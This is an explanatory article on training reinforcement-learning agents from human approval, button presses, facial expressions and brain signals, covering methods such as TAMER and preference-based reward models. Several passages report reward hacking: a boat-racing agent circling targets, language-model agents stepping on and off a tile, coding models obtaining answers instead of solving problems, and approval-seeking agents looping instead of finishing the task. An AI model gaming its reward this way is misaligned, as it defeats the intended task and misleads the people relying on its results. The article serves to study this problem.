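# Social approval and disapproval as a reward signal for AI agents

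## Replacing a written reward with people's reactions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program or robot, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In most systems the reward comes from a formula that the designers wrote before training began, but it can also come from social approval. People watch the agent and react with praise, a frown or the press of a button, and software turns each reaction into an approval signal, a number that the agent learns from as its reward. The number is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. An observer is anyone who sees some of what the agent does and reacts to it, whether or not they mean to teach.

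Researchers have tried replacing written rewards with people's reactions in several kinds of programs. With the TAMER method, game-playing programs learned from people's button presses. A program called Cobot took its rewards from the members of an online chat community. More recently, researchers have tried using the hearts and thumbs that users give chatbots.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot holding a parcel stands on square 1 of a corridor ten squares long, with a door at square 10. The robot can step forward, step back, or put the parcel down. Stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is, and putting the parcel down ends the attempt. The robot's situation (called its "state" in textbooks) is the square it is standing on. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. "Always step forward" is a policy, but a useless one because the robot never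 puts the parcel down. The designers set a reward of 1 for putting the parcel down on square 10 and 0 for everything else.

Eight of the nine steps towards the door lead only to another step, so an agent that looked no further than its next reward would get nowhere. Standard algorithms therefore aim for a discounted sum of rewards:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, a delivery on the tenth action (the fastest possible) is worth about 0.91 and a delivery on the hundredth about 0.37, so the robot does better by delivering sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so all actions are equally good for a robot on square 1.

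Nobody tells the robot which action was right, so it has to explore. One common method is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one the rest of the time. At the start, no action looks better than the others, so every choice is random. A robot that picks among its three actions at random delivers the parcel about once in 6,765 attempts. All the other attempts end in a reward of 0 and teach it almost nothing.

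### Why written rewards go wrong

Adding a reward of, say, 0.1 for each step forward gives the robot useful feedback from the first minute, but the best policy under this reward never delivers the parcel. A robot that shuttles forever between two squares collects 0.1 on every second action, for a discounted total of about 5.0, while a robot that walks straight to the door and delivers collects about 1.8. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

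OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of this problem. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would track the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a secluded lagoon where it could circle repeatedly through three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still outscored human players by 20 percent on average.

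Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) offer a partial fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies the extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, in this case higher for squares nearer the door, and rewards the robot with γΦ(new square) − Φ(old square) for each move. A step back then loses roughly what the step forward earned, so the robot no longer gains from a round trip. But this helps only if somebody has already written down the goal correctly. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as badly chosen rewards for intermediate steps, and adds that specifying the final outcome can also be hard.

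Writing a reward is hard even for professionals. For their 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward formula by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent should stay fed but cannot eat while it is thirsty. Of these, 53% wrote a formula whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. The experts tended to treat the reward as a judgement of how good each action was in its situation, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Approval is roughly this kind of judgement, so using a bystander's reactions as the reward does not remove the mismatch.

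More capable learners still have this problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the boat race as a text game, with reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and trained language models on it. The models learned to step on and off a single tile. The two largest, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, ended with a reward of about +22 and a true score near 0, when completed laps would have earned about +50. These results call for some caution because the prompts did not mention the goal, and one much larger model that the researchers tested without this training did complete laps. In practical software work, Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that frontier coding models, whose reward is a passing test suite, often get hold of the answer to a hard problem instead of working it out.

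### The substitution, step by step

Put a person in the corridor and the loop runs like this:

1. The robot, on square 4, steps forward.
2. The person sees the step and nods.
3. Software records the nod as +1. A frown would count as −1, and no visible reaction as 0.
4. The learning algorithm raises its estimate for "step forward on square 4", and the policy picks that action more often.

A simple rule for the last step is new estimate = old estimate + α × (signal − old estimate), where α sets how far one reaction moves the estimate. Suppose a nod counts as 1, a frown counts as −1, α is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0. One nod raises the estimate to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. A frown then lowers it to about 0.09.

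The policy and the exploration are the same as before, but the reward now comes from people's reactions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), also describes systems that add the human reward to a written one and train the agent on the sum. The third step still uses a formula, because somebody has decided that a nod adds as much reward as a frown subtracts.

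The update rule above treats each reaction as a judgment of the last action alone, which amounts to setting γ to 0. An algorithm could also treat reactions as ordinary reward and try to accumulate as much as possible over the long run. The robot would then choose its steps partly for the nods they might bring later, which can lead to quite different behaviour.

The idea is older than the term "reinforcement learning". In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write something like a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind directly. In one simple kind of child machine, a punishment signal from the teacher would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely to recur. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had taught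 one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. The corridor robot has 3 possible actions on each of 10 squares, which gives 59,049 possible policies. Singling out one of them can take at least sixteen yes-or-no reactions, even if every reaction is perfectly informative. That is manageable for a corridor, but Turing pointed out that a pupil learning a long poem this way would end up very sore. He concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language.

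### The case for using approval

Four premises support the swap. All of them are claims about people, and any of them could turn out false in a given setting.

People can recognise good conduct that they cannot define. Anyone watching the boat spin in its lagoon would know within seconds that something was wrong, but defining "racing properly" in terms of what is on the screen would be hard. OpenAI's researchers suggested, but did not show, that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the circling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would capture the task. People can only judge conduct this way if they see enough of it. Someone who watches a delivery robot leave with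 a parcel and return without it cannot tell whether the robot delivered the parcel or dumped it.

Reacting takes no programming skill, so the people who live or work with an agent could train it. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and got usable judgements. But Najar and Chetouani point out that hand-coding the meaning of each signal takes expertise, and that it stops teachers from using the signals that come naturally to them. One response is to build systems that learn what a teacher's signals mean.

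Reactions also arrive often, while success at the task is rare. The random robot makes thousands of attempts before its first delivery, but a person in the corridor can respond to its first step. This is probably the most practical attraction of using reactions, although they are still infrequent compared with the amount of feedback a modern learning algorithm uses. Christiano and colleagues worked with agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply the reward directly for all of it.

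The remaining assumption is that reactions follow local norms. People in one building may want a delivery robot to stop for anyone in its path, while people in another would rather it kept moving and stayed close to the wall. The robot could learn the difference from frowns, without anyone writing a rule for each building. This requires that the people who react share the norms of the place, and that their reactions are caused by a breach of those norms rather than by a bad mood or the novelty of a robot in the hallway.

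### Approval is not the only human signal

People can teach an agent in other ways, though researchers name them inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani sort the signals by what the teacher does and when. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, for instance by steering the robot to the door by remote control. An instruction, such as "step forward now", comes before the action and specifies it. A correction comes afterwards and supplies the action the robot should have taken. Approval and disapproval also come afterwards, but they indicate only how good or bad the action was. A frown on square 4 marks the last action as bad, and the robot has to find a better one by itself.

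Approval therefore gives the agent less information than a correction does, but it is easier for a person to provide. Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which people would struggle to operate but whose behavior they can still judge.

Comparison, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, is closer to approval. Najar and Chetouani class it as evaluative feedback, alongside praise and criticism, but it works differently enough to treat separately.

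The standard reference is a set of 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which agents learned to play Atari video games or control simulated robots. Software selected pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A contractor marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the agent's reward. Contractors kept comparing new clips as the agent trained, which helped to stop the agent from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

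The link between rewards and choices is a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If R₁ and R₂ are the model's summed rewards for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

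People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, the agent learned most of the original tasks without access to their real scores. It learned new behaviours that had no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human time. At the time, these were by far the most complex behaviours anyone had taught from human feedback, and developers later used the same method to tune chatbots.

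Most of that saving came from the reward model, and a reward model can learn from approval too. The comparisons contributed a judgement that people found easier to give than a score in some of these tasks. But comparisons lack a zero point. If 5 is added to every reward in the formula, the predictions for clips of equal length stay the same. A person shown one clip of the robot dropping the parcel on square 2 and another of it dropping the parcel on square 3 may well prefer one, though both are failures. An observer who frowns at both conveys that neither is acceptable. Someone also has to prepare two clips and ask for a comparison, whereas people in a corridor wince without being asked when the robot drops the parcel.

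## How approval is expressed and turned into a number

Feedback is explicit when people give it on purpose to rate the agent, as with a button press, and implicit when it would have occurred anyway, as with a wince. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) treats signals from inside the body, such as brain activity, as a third kind, though other researchers count them as implicit. A wince takes no extra effort from the person, but before a robot can learn from it, software must detect it, classify it as approval or disapproval, and assign it a value. A button press needs almost none of this processing. Moving from buttons to speech, faces and brain signals reduces the effort people make but requires the software to infer more.

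### Buttons and spoken praise

In most button systems one key means +1 and another means −1, so the software doesn't have to detect the signal and is unlikely to misread it. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, defend the two-value scale by arguing that finer ratings require observers who understand the task well and can score it objectively. But with only two values, an agent gets the same −1 for swerving slightly as for throwing a parcel down the stairs. Some systems recover part of the difference by adding up repeated presses, so that three presses count for more than one.

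The bigger problem with buttons is that people stop pressing them. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train game-playing agents for up to 15 minutes each. The number of presses rose at first and then fell steeply. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) attribute such declines to boredom and fatigue.

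Spoken praise leaves people's hands free. In a simple system, a speech recogniser converts the sound into text and a program looks up the words on a list, where "good" might count as +1 and "no" as −1. This method discards most of what people say. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway and found that customers volunteered information about what was going on. A customer who says there is no cup under the spout has identified the fault, but the simple system would give the learner only −1. Language was also an obstacle, since nine of the 39 recorded interactions included speech in a language other than English, and the researchers dropped the audio of one because they could not transcribe it. Earlier experiments that Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) review in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* suggest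 that spoken feedback depends heavily on the task, while visible signs of emotion carry over better between settings.

### Faces and tones of voice

The simplest way to score a face is to classify the expression and look up its value in a fixed table. For a small robot car in a maze, Arakawa and colleagues used a neural network that sorts faces into eight categories. They scored happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1.

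Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, blends the categories and adds the voice:

reward = k₁(w₁ · x₁) + k₂(w₂ · x₂)

Here x₁ lists how strongly the software detects each emotion in the face, and x₂ does the same for the voice. The designer chooses a weight for each emotion (w₁ and w₂) and how much the face counts relative to the voice (k₁ and k₂). On people it had not seen in training, the face model was right 69% of the time, but the three voice models were right only 33% or 34% of the time. The voice models' developers had reported between 57% and 80% on their own test data.

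Kingsford also tested the reward without a robot, by comparing it with human ratings of 437 ten-second YouTube clips. Each rating measured how desirable it would have been for a robot to cause the scene. The correlation was 0.49, so the reward accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The worst errors were on neutral scenes in which people were worked up, which the software often classified as fear or anger.

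A designer who uses a fixed table assumes they already know what each expression means. Learning the meaning from data instead requires a separate record of what the person thought. In the museum study, Li and colleagues used key presses as that record. Visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario with TAMER, a method in which the agent learns to predict people's key presses. A camera filmed each visitor's face, but only the key presses trained the agent. The researchers told one group that their expressions would also count, showed a second group a leaderboard of their family's or friends' scores, did both for a third group and did neither for a fourth. After exclusions, 498 people remained.

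The researchers cut a two-second clip around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a network to tell from the face alone whether the press had been positive or negative. They tested it only on people who were not in its training data, and random guessing would have been right about half the time. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors who had no leaderboard and did not believe that their expressions counted, 70% for those with only the belief, 73% for those with only the leaderboard, and 78% for those with both. People with a reason to exaggerate were easier to read, so the best result comes from expressions that were partly deliberate.

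To test whether such readings could train an agent, the researchers replaced each key press in the recorded games with the network's prediction. In the three groups where the network was less accurate, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random signals. In the fourth, they scored around 10, while agents that received the true sign of every press scored about 20. The first score is half the second, though the researchers call them close, and both are low in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

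The same simulation offers some evidence that the strength of a reaction matters. Performance fell partway through training, when visitors began teaching extra behaviors such as picking up mushrooms. Agents that learned from the original weighted presses recovered, but agents that learned only from the plus or minus sign of each press did not.

### Observers who were not trying to teach

Unlike the museum visitors, who knew that they were training something, the people observed by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* had no intention of teaching. The researchers used money to give them a known goal. The 17 participants, mostly computer science students, started with $12 each and paid $4 per session to hire a simulated taxi. The taxi drove around an 8-by-8 grid and earned its observer $6 for each passenger, with fines of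 $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. After each session, the researchers paid out winnings and collected fines in poker chips to make them feel real. They told participants that they were recording reactions for research, but not how they would use them.

Each person watched three sessions. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so viewers had plenty to react to. Existing software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video. A neural network then took a short run of these measurements and estimated the probability that the taxi had just gained 6, lost 1 or lost 5. The network had no information about the taxi's position or action, so in principle it could also work on reactions to other tasks.

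The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of the three objects inferred from people's reactions with the correct ranking. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random guesses. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the faces next to a version of the game with the objects disguised. They averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on sessions held back from training (p = 0.002), though these sessions came from the same 17 people as the training data.

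In a live test, ten new observers watched a taxi that used their reactions to revise its beliefs about the objects. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a randomly driving taxi, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. The test was informal because of the pandemic, with unpaid friends of the researchers observing from their own homes. The researchers suspect the results were worse because these observers had no money at stake.

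The network also transferred to a physical robot arm whose task was to put aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven short episodes, earning $2 for each can the arm put in the bin and losing $1 for any other object. Averaging the network's scores over all observers gave a ranking of eight arm movements that had a tau of 0.70 with the true ranking. This is the strongest result in the paper, and the averaging probably helped a lot.

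Converting facial reactions into numbers lost much of the detail. Reactions to a $1 fine looked much like reactions to a $5 fine. The researchers also failed to predict finer quantities, such as how much better an action was than the alternatives. Smiles were among the most common expressions but did not correlate strongly with good or bad events, which is a problem for any table that scores "happy" as +1. Frowns and nods were more informative.

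Both studies also made the software's task much easier by selecting the footage. Li and colleagues used only clips in which somebody had pressed a key, and Cui and colleagues trained their network only on moments when the taxi had hit something. Neither network had to learn from ordinary footage to recognize when a face was not reacting to the agent at all, which is what a robot in a corridor would see most of the time.

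### Brain signals

When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a brief electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes in a cap record it as a negative peak roughly 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a positive peak at about 200 to 500 milliseconds. A classifier trained on labelled recordings then estimates the probability that a stretch of signal contains this response. The observer must pay attention but need not press, say or show anything.

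Poole and Lee describe several ways to score the result. Many systems record −1 when the classifier detects an error response. In one by Iturrate and colleagues, a simulated robot arm received −0.5 or −1 depending on the severity of the mistake, and +1 when no error response appeared. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, avoid the yes-or-no decision:

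reward = 1 − p

where p is the estimated probability that the observer perceived an error. A clear error response, with p at 0.9, gives a reward of 0.1, and a doubtful one, with p at 0.5, gives 0.5.

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. They added it to a basic reward that credited success and penalized collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm trained with a detailed hand-designed reward and 0% for one trained with the basic reward alone. The improvement over 0% is more convincing than their description of 39% as comparable to 54%. That description is generous, although success rates varied so widely between runs that the gap is hard to interpret.

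The software replayed brain recordings of 12 people from an earlier experiment with a different task, so nobody was watching this arm. The classifier was 70% to 90% accurate for most of them, but barely better than chance for a few. Earlier systems had worked with lower accuracy. Poole and Lee describe one by Xu and colleagues that averaged 73% and made agents learn faster for most participants. Another, by Luo and colleagues, averaged 67% and did slightly worse than explicit feedback. In a third experiment, results were mixed for people whose signals were classified with less than 65% accuracy.

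Error responses also contain no praise. At best they mark mistakes, so the designer has to decide what reward to assign when no error response occurs. A few researchers have tried to use a different brain response as a positive signal, but Poole and Lee consider it unclear whether this would work beyond the original tasks.

### A realistic observer, and how many reactions it takes

Feedback can be noisy for reasons other than misreading. Arakawa and colleagues describe an observer who gives only +1 or −1, reacts late, often does not react at all, and leaves before the agent has finished learning. If the reactions are natural expressions, software also mistakes some approval for disapproval and some disapproval for approval. Earlier experiments had included some of these properties but never all of them together.

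The researchers wrote programs that imitated the first four properties and had them watch agents in two small grid games. In the simulation, 30% of reactions arrived at once, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. An agent that treats every reaction as a verdict on its latest action would therefore credit the wrong action 70% of the time. When such an agent simply added the reactions to its ordinary reward, it learned faster than an agent without reactions as long as there was no delay. With the delay, the advantage disappeared. (Methods for assigning a late reaction to an earlier action belong with the learning rules.)

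Agents that relied on reactions alone did particularly badly when reactions were rare, and stopped improving once the observer left. DQN-TAMER, which Arakawa and colleagues proposed, performed best under all of these conditions. It keeps separate estimates of ordinary reward and human reactions, and gradually reduces the weight of the reactions. In the demonstration with the robot car and a real person's face, the software reversed the sign of about 15% of the reactions, but the car still learned its maze.

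A worked example shows why an agent can survive such errors, and what they cost. Suppose the corridor robot has a face reader that is right 70% of the time, which is what Li and colleagues achieved with visitors who believed that their expressions counted. The robot collects several independent reactions to the same action on the same square and goes with the majority. With three reactions, the chance that all three readings are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. In general, for an odd number n of reactions,

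P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n readings are right.

| Independent reactions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 31 | 99% |

The robot has 3 actions on each of 10 squares. At 15 reactions for each of these 30 combinations, it needs 450 reactions to judge them all with 95% confidence in each judgment, and one or two judgments would probably still be wrong. If the person visibly reacts to only one step in five, this takes 2,250 steps with somebody watching. Reaching 95% confidence in one judgment takes only 7 reactions if the robot reads them correctly 78% of the time, but about 270 if it reads them correctly 55% of the time.

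An agent can learn from noisy approval without taking votes. Under the simple update rule from the corridor example, with 30% of the signs reversed, its estimate would hover around 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for an action that deserves +1 and around −0.4 for one that deserves −1. The noise shrinks the difference between the estimates but still leaves good actions ranked above bad ones. With 15% of the signs reversed, as in the car demonstration, the averages would be 0.7 and −0.7.

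All of this depends on the errors being independent. Thirty video frames of one ambiguous frown shouldn't be counted as thirty reactions, because they are likely to share the same error. Combining reactions also makes the verdict worse if the reader is wrong more often than right. If observers tend to grin when the robot fails, so that the reader gets failures right only 30% of the time, fifteen reactions to a failure produce the wrong verdict 95% of the time.

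### Silence, politeness and laughter

Silence is the most common response and the hardest to score, because someone who does not react may be satisfied, bored, or looking at something else. In the museum study, the agent stopped learning until the next key press. Poole and Lee find that some systems using brain signals treat a missing error response as no feedback, while others assume the agent acted correctly and record +1.

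The formula that Kim and colleagues use presumes innocence, so any action that nobody perceives as an error earns close to the full reward of 1. A robot that stands harmlessly in a corner might earn nearly as much as one that does its job, so it also needs a separate reward for finishing the task. Treating silence as zero avoids this problem but discards information. For example, if a trainer usually praises good steps, the absence of praise suggests that a step was bad. Li and colleagues describe a method by Loftin and colleagues that models the trainer's habits to interpret silence. It learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a plain number.

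A more basic difficulty is that people often notice a mistake without showing it. Janssens and colleagues recorded 40 people in 240 scripted conversations about recipes with a social robot, which interrupted them, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant remarks. After replying to each robot utterance, people pressed a button to report whether they had perceived a mistake. Models predicting these reports from people's faces did barely better than chance. The models succeeded on a separate set of short clips with exaggerated expressions of confusion, so weak software alone does not explain the result. Human raters who watched the conversations also identified only about half of the planted mistakes.

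People probably often showed little visible reaction, perhaps out of politeness or indifference towards a machine. The button may also have contributed, because people who are about to report a mistake have less reason to frown at it. Better cameras and larger networks may therefore not help much in conversations of this kind.

This study also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. People reported a mistake in 27% of the exchanges, so a program that always answered "no mistake" would be right 73% of the time. The museum study's 70% is a better result because positive and negative presses were almost equally common there. Janssens and colleagues cite accuracies of up to 96.8% for software that recognises basic emotions, but it learns from extreme, textbook expressions that people rarely make in ordinary life.

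When people react to a failure, they may laugh. In the hallway study by Stiber and colleagues, the coffee robot made 43 errors, some programmed and some not, such as forgetting the capsule or failing to pick up the cup. People laughed at 35% of the errors, but they also laughed when nothing was going wrong in 33% of the interactions. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an interaction lasted over five minutes on average and an error was much shorter. Laughter is therefore probably more frequent around errors. Still, a laugh by itself is weak evidence of a failure, and a table that scores happy faces as +1 would reward the robot for errors that make people laugh.

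The people in the hallway also reacted to each other, to their phones and to their surroundings. Groups gave more signals than individuals did, both relevant and irrelevant. A laboratory removes most of the irrelevant signals. Cui and colleagues tested their observers in an isolated room with nothing to watch but the agent, and they warn that distracted users would affect learning in unexpected ways.

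Most of the recent work tries only to detect that a robot has made an error, which is a more modest aim than training an agent. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded bystanders with a neck-worn camera that films the chin, and reconstructed the rest of the face from that view. Their detector outperformed standard facial analysis of ordinary video, but it generalised best to new data from people it had already learned from. This is a greater limitation for a robot in a public corridor, which keeps meeting strangers, than for one that serves a single household and could be trained on its members. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to failures by a medical robot that fetches items, cites research in which such cues appeared before people complained or gave up, so even an unreliable detector could be useful as an early warning.

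A robot that can't tell what a blank face means can also ask. Janssens and colleagues recommend designing conversations to draw out feedback where the robot needs it. This loses part of the appeal of implicit feedback, because the person has to make an effort again, but answering a few well-timed questions would be less tiring than pressing a button for every step.

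## Judging one action or pursuing approval over time

A learning algorithm can use approval, such as a nod, to judge only the action just taken, with a discount factor of 0, or it can try to maximize total approval over time, with a discount factor close to 1. Given the same reactions, a robot trained the first way may deliver its parcel while one trained the second way never does.

### How TAMER works

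*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is the best-known method that treats each reaction as a judgment of a single action. Knox and Stone assumed that a person who reacts to an action has already considered where it will lead. Someone who sees a delivery robot turn away from the door, for example, can frown at once, without waiting for the parcel to arrive late. If the person has already considered the consequences, the algorithm doesn't need to calculate them by adding up future reactions.

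The agent repeats four steps:

1. For each action it could take, it predicts how the person would react.
2. It takes the action with the highest predicted reaction.
3. If the person presses a key, software divides the press among the agent's recent actions.
4. The agent compares the press with its prediction and adjusts the prediction formula to reduce the error.

The last step is supervised learning, which means fitting a formula to labelled examples. For the puzzle game Tetris, the formula was a weighted sum:

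predicted reaction = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₁f₂₁

Each f measures how a move would change the board, for example by raising a column or burying a hole under blocks. After a press, each weight changes by α × error × f. Disapproval of a move that buries a hole therefore lowers the prediction for other moves that bury holes, even on boards the agent has never seen.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains two choices in TAMER that are unusual in reinforcement learning. TAMER makes no update when the trainer doesn't press a key, because the trainer may have stopped watching. The agent also doesn't explore by taking random actions, because an attentive trainer will keep punishing a bad action until the agent rates another one higher. This approach fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

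The third step deals with late reactions. A fast agent may take several more actions before the person's finger reaches the key, and working out which action a reaction refers to is called credit assignment. With an ordinary reward, such as a win at the end of a chess game, any earlier move might deserve the credit. TAMER only has to search the last second or so. Knox and Stone start from a probability curve, f(x), for how long people take to react. An action's share of the credit is the area under the curve for the period the action lasted, counted in seconds before the press:

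credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the action's end to its start

Their example curve is a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28. They also give no credit to anything in the last 0.2 seconds, because nobody reacts that fast. If the curve begins at that point, it is

f(x) = ((x − 0.2) / 0.28²) × e^(−(x − 0.2) / 0.28)

and it peaks about half a second before the press. Suppose the corridor robot takes a step every half second, and the person presses +1 just as a step ends. That step gets 29% of the credit, the step before it gets 49%, the one before that gets 17%, and all earlier steps share the remaining 5%. If α is 0.2 and all the predictions are at 0, the press raises the prediction for the latest step by about 0.06 and for the step before it by about 0.10. Some of the credit inevitably goes to steps that the person did not mean.

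### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Four of them had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece would land and made less than one move per second, so each press could go to a single move. After two practice runs, trainers did a third that counted. Knox and Stone compared it with published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

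| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Ramon and Driessens's reinforcement learner | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Szita and Lorincz's policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Böhm and colleagues' genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, even allowing for the trainers' practice runs, but the slow learners eventually cleared more than 5,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped reacting by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The software probably limited the agent as much as the trainers did. *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a public demonstration in which the agent used 46 measurements of the board instead of 21. By an anecdotal estimate, good trainers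 could then get five to ten times as many lines per game, which is still far fewer than the slow learners cleared.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acts about seven times per second, so each key press has to cover several actions. Knox and Stone gave equal weight to every moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press. Nineteen people each trained an agent for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run counting as practice.

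Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received −1 for every step until the car got out. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. TAMER agents consistently beat the 3-attempt version. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, then did about as well. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The tuning took fifty or more rounds of trial runs that do not count towards Sarsa(λ)'s learning time, so the comparison, if anything, favors Sarsa(λ).

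### A loop that pays better than delivery

What would have happened if these agents had tried to accumulate approval? Put the corridor robot three steps from the door and, to keep the sums short, let the attempt end when it gets there. The person watching gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

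The robot could instead step forward once and then alternate forward and back for ever. A forward-and-back pair is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the pairs repeat every two steps, so the total is

1 + 0.9 × 0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.61

An agent that seeks the most approval over time therefore never delivers the parcel. On the square next to the door, stepping forward would earn one last nod, while turning back loses half a point but allows the robot to keep earning nods. With a discount factor of 0, the robot considers only the immediate reward, which is +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for turning back, so it steps forward each time and delivers the parcel.

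For these reactions, the loop becomes the better choice once the discount factor rises above about 0.82. An especially warm reaction at the door can outweigh it, but must be worth more than 2.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and more than 24.6 at 0.99. Stronger disapproval works better, because the problem comes from people praising more than they blame. If a step back loses a full point, the loop has no net reward and the robot delivers at any discount factor below 1.

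### How often trainers create such loops

Most people praise more than they blame, according to *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014). Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers gave more praise than blame even though their Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, about 70% of all reactions were positive. A 2025 paper on TAMER, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, explores whether a robot's appearance contributes to this bias.

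Knox and Stone first tested the consequences without new trainers. They used each of the 19 models of people's reactions from the Mountain Car experiment as the reward for a reinforcement learner, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The learner had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance in the last 500 attempts, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. All five agents that the researchers inspected were going round in circles.

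These trainers had been reacting to a short-sighted agent and might have reacted differently to one that planned ahead. The second experiment therefore used live training. Knox and Stone recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept data from 42 of them. Each person taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route takes 19 moves. Training ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The researchers randomly assigned people to agents with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

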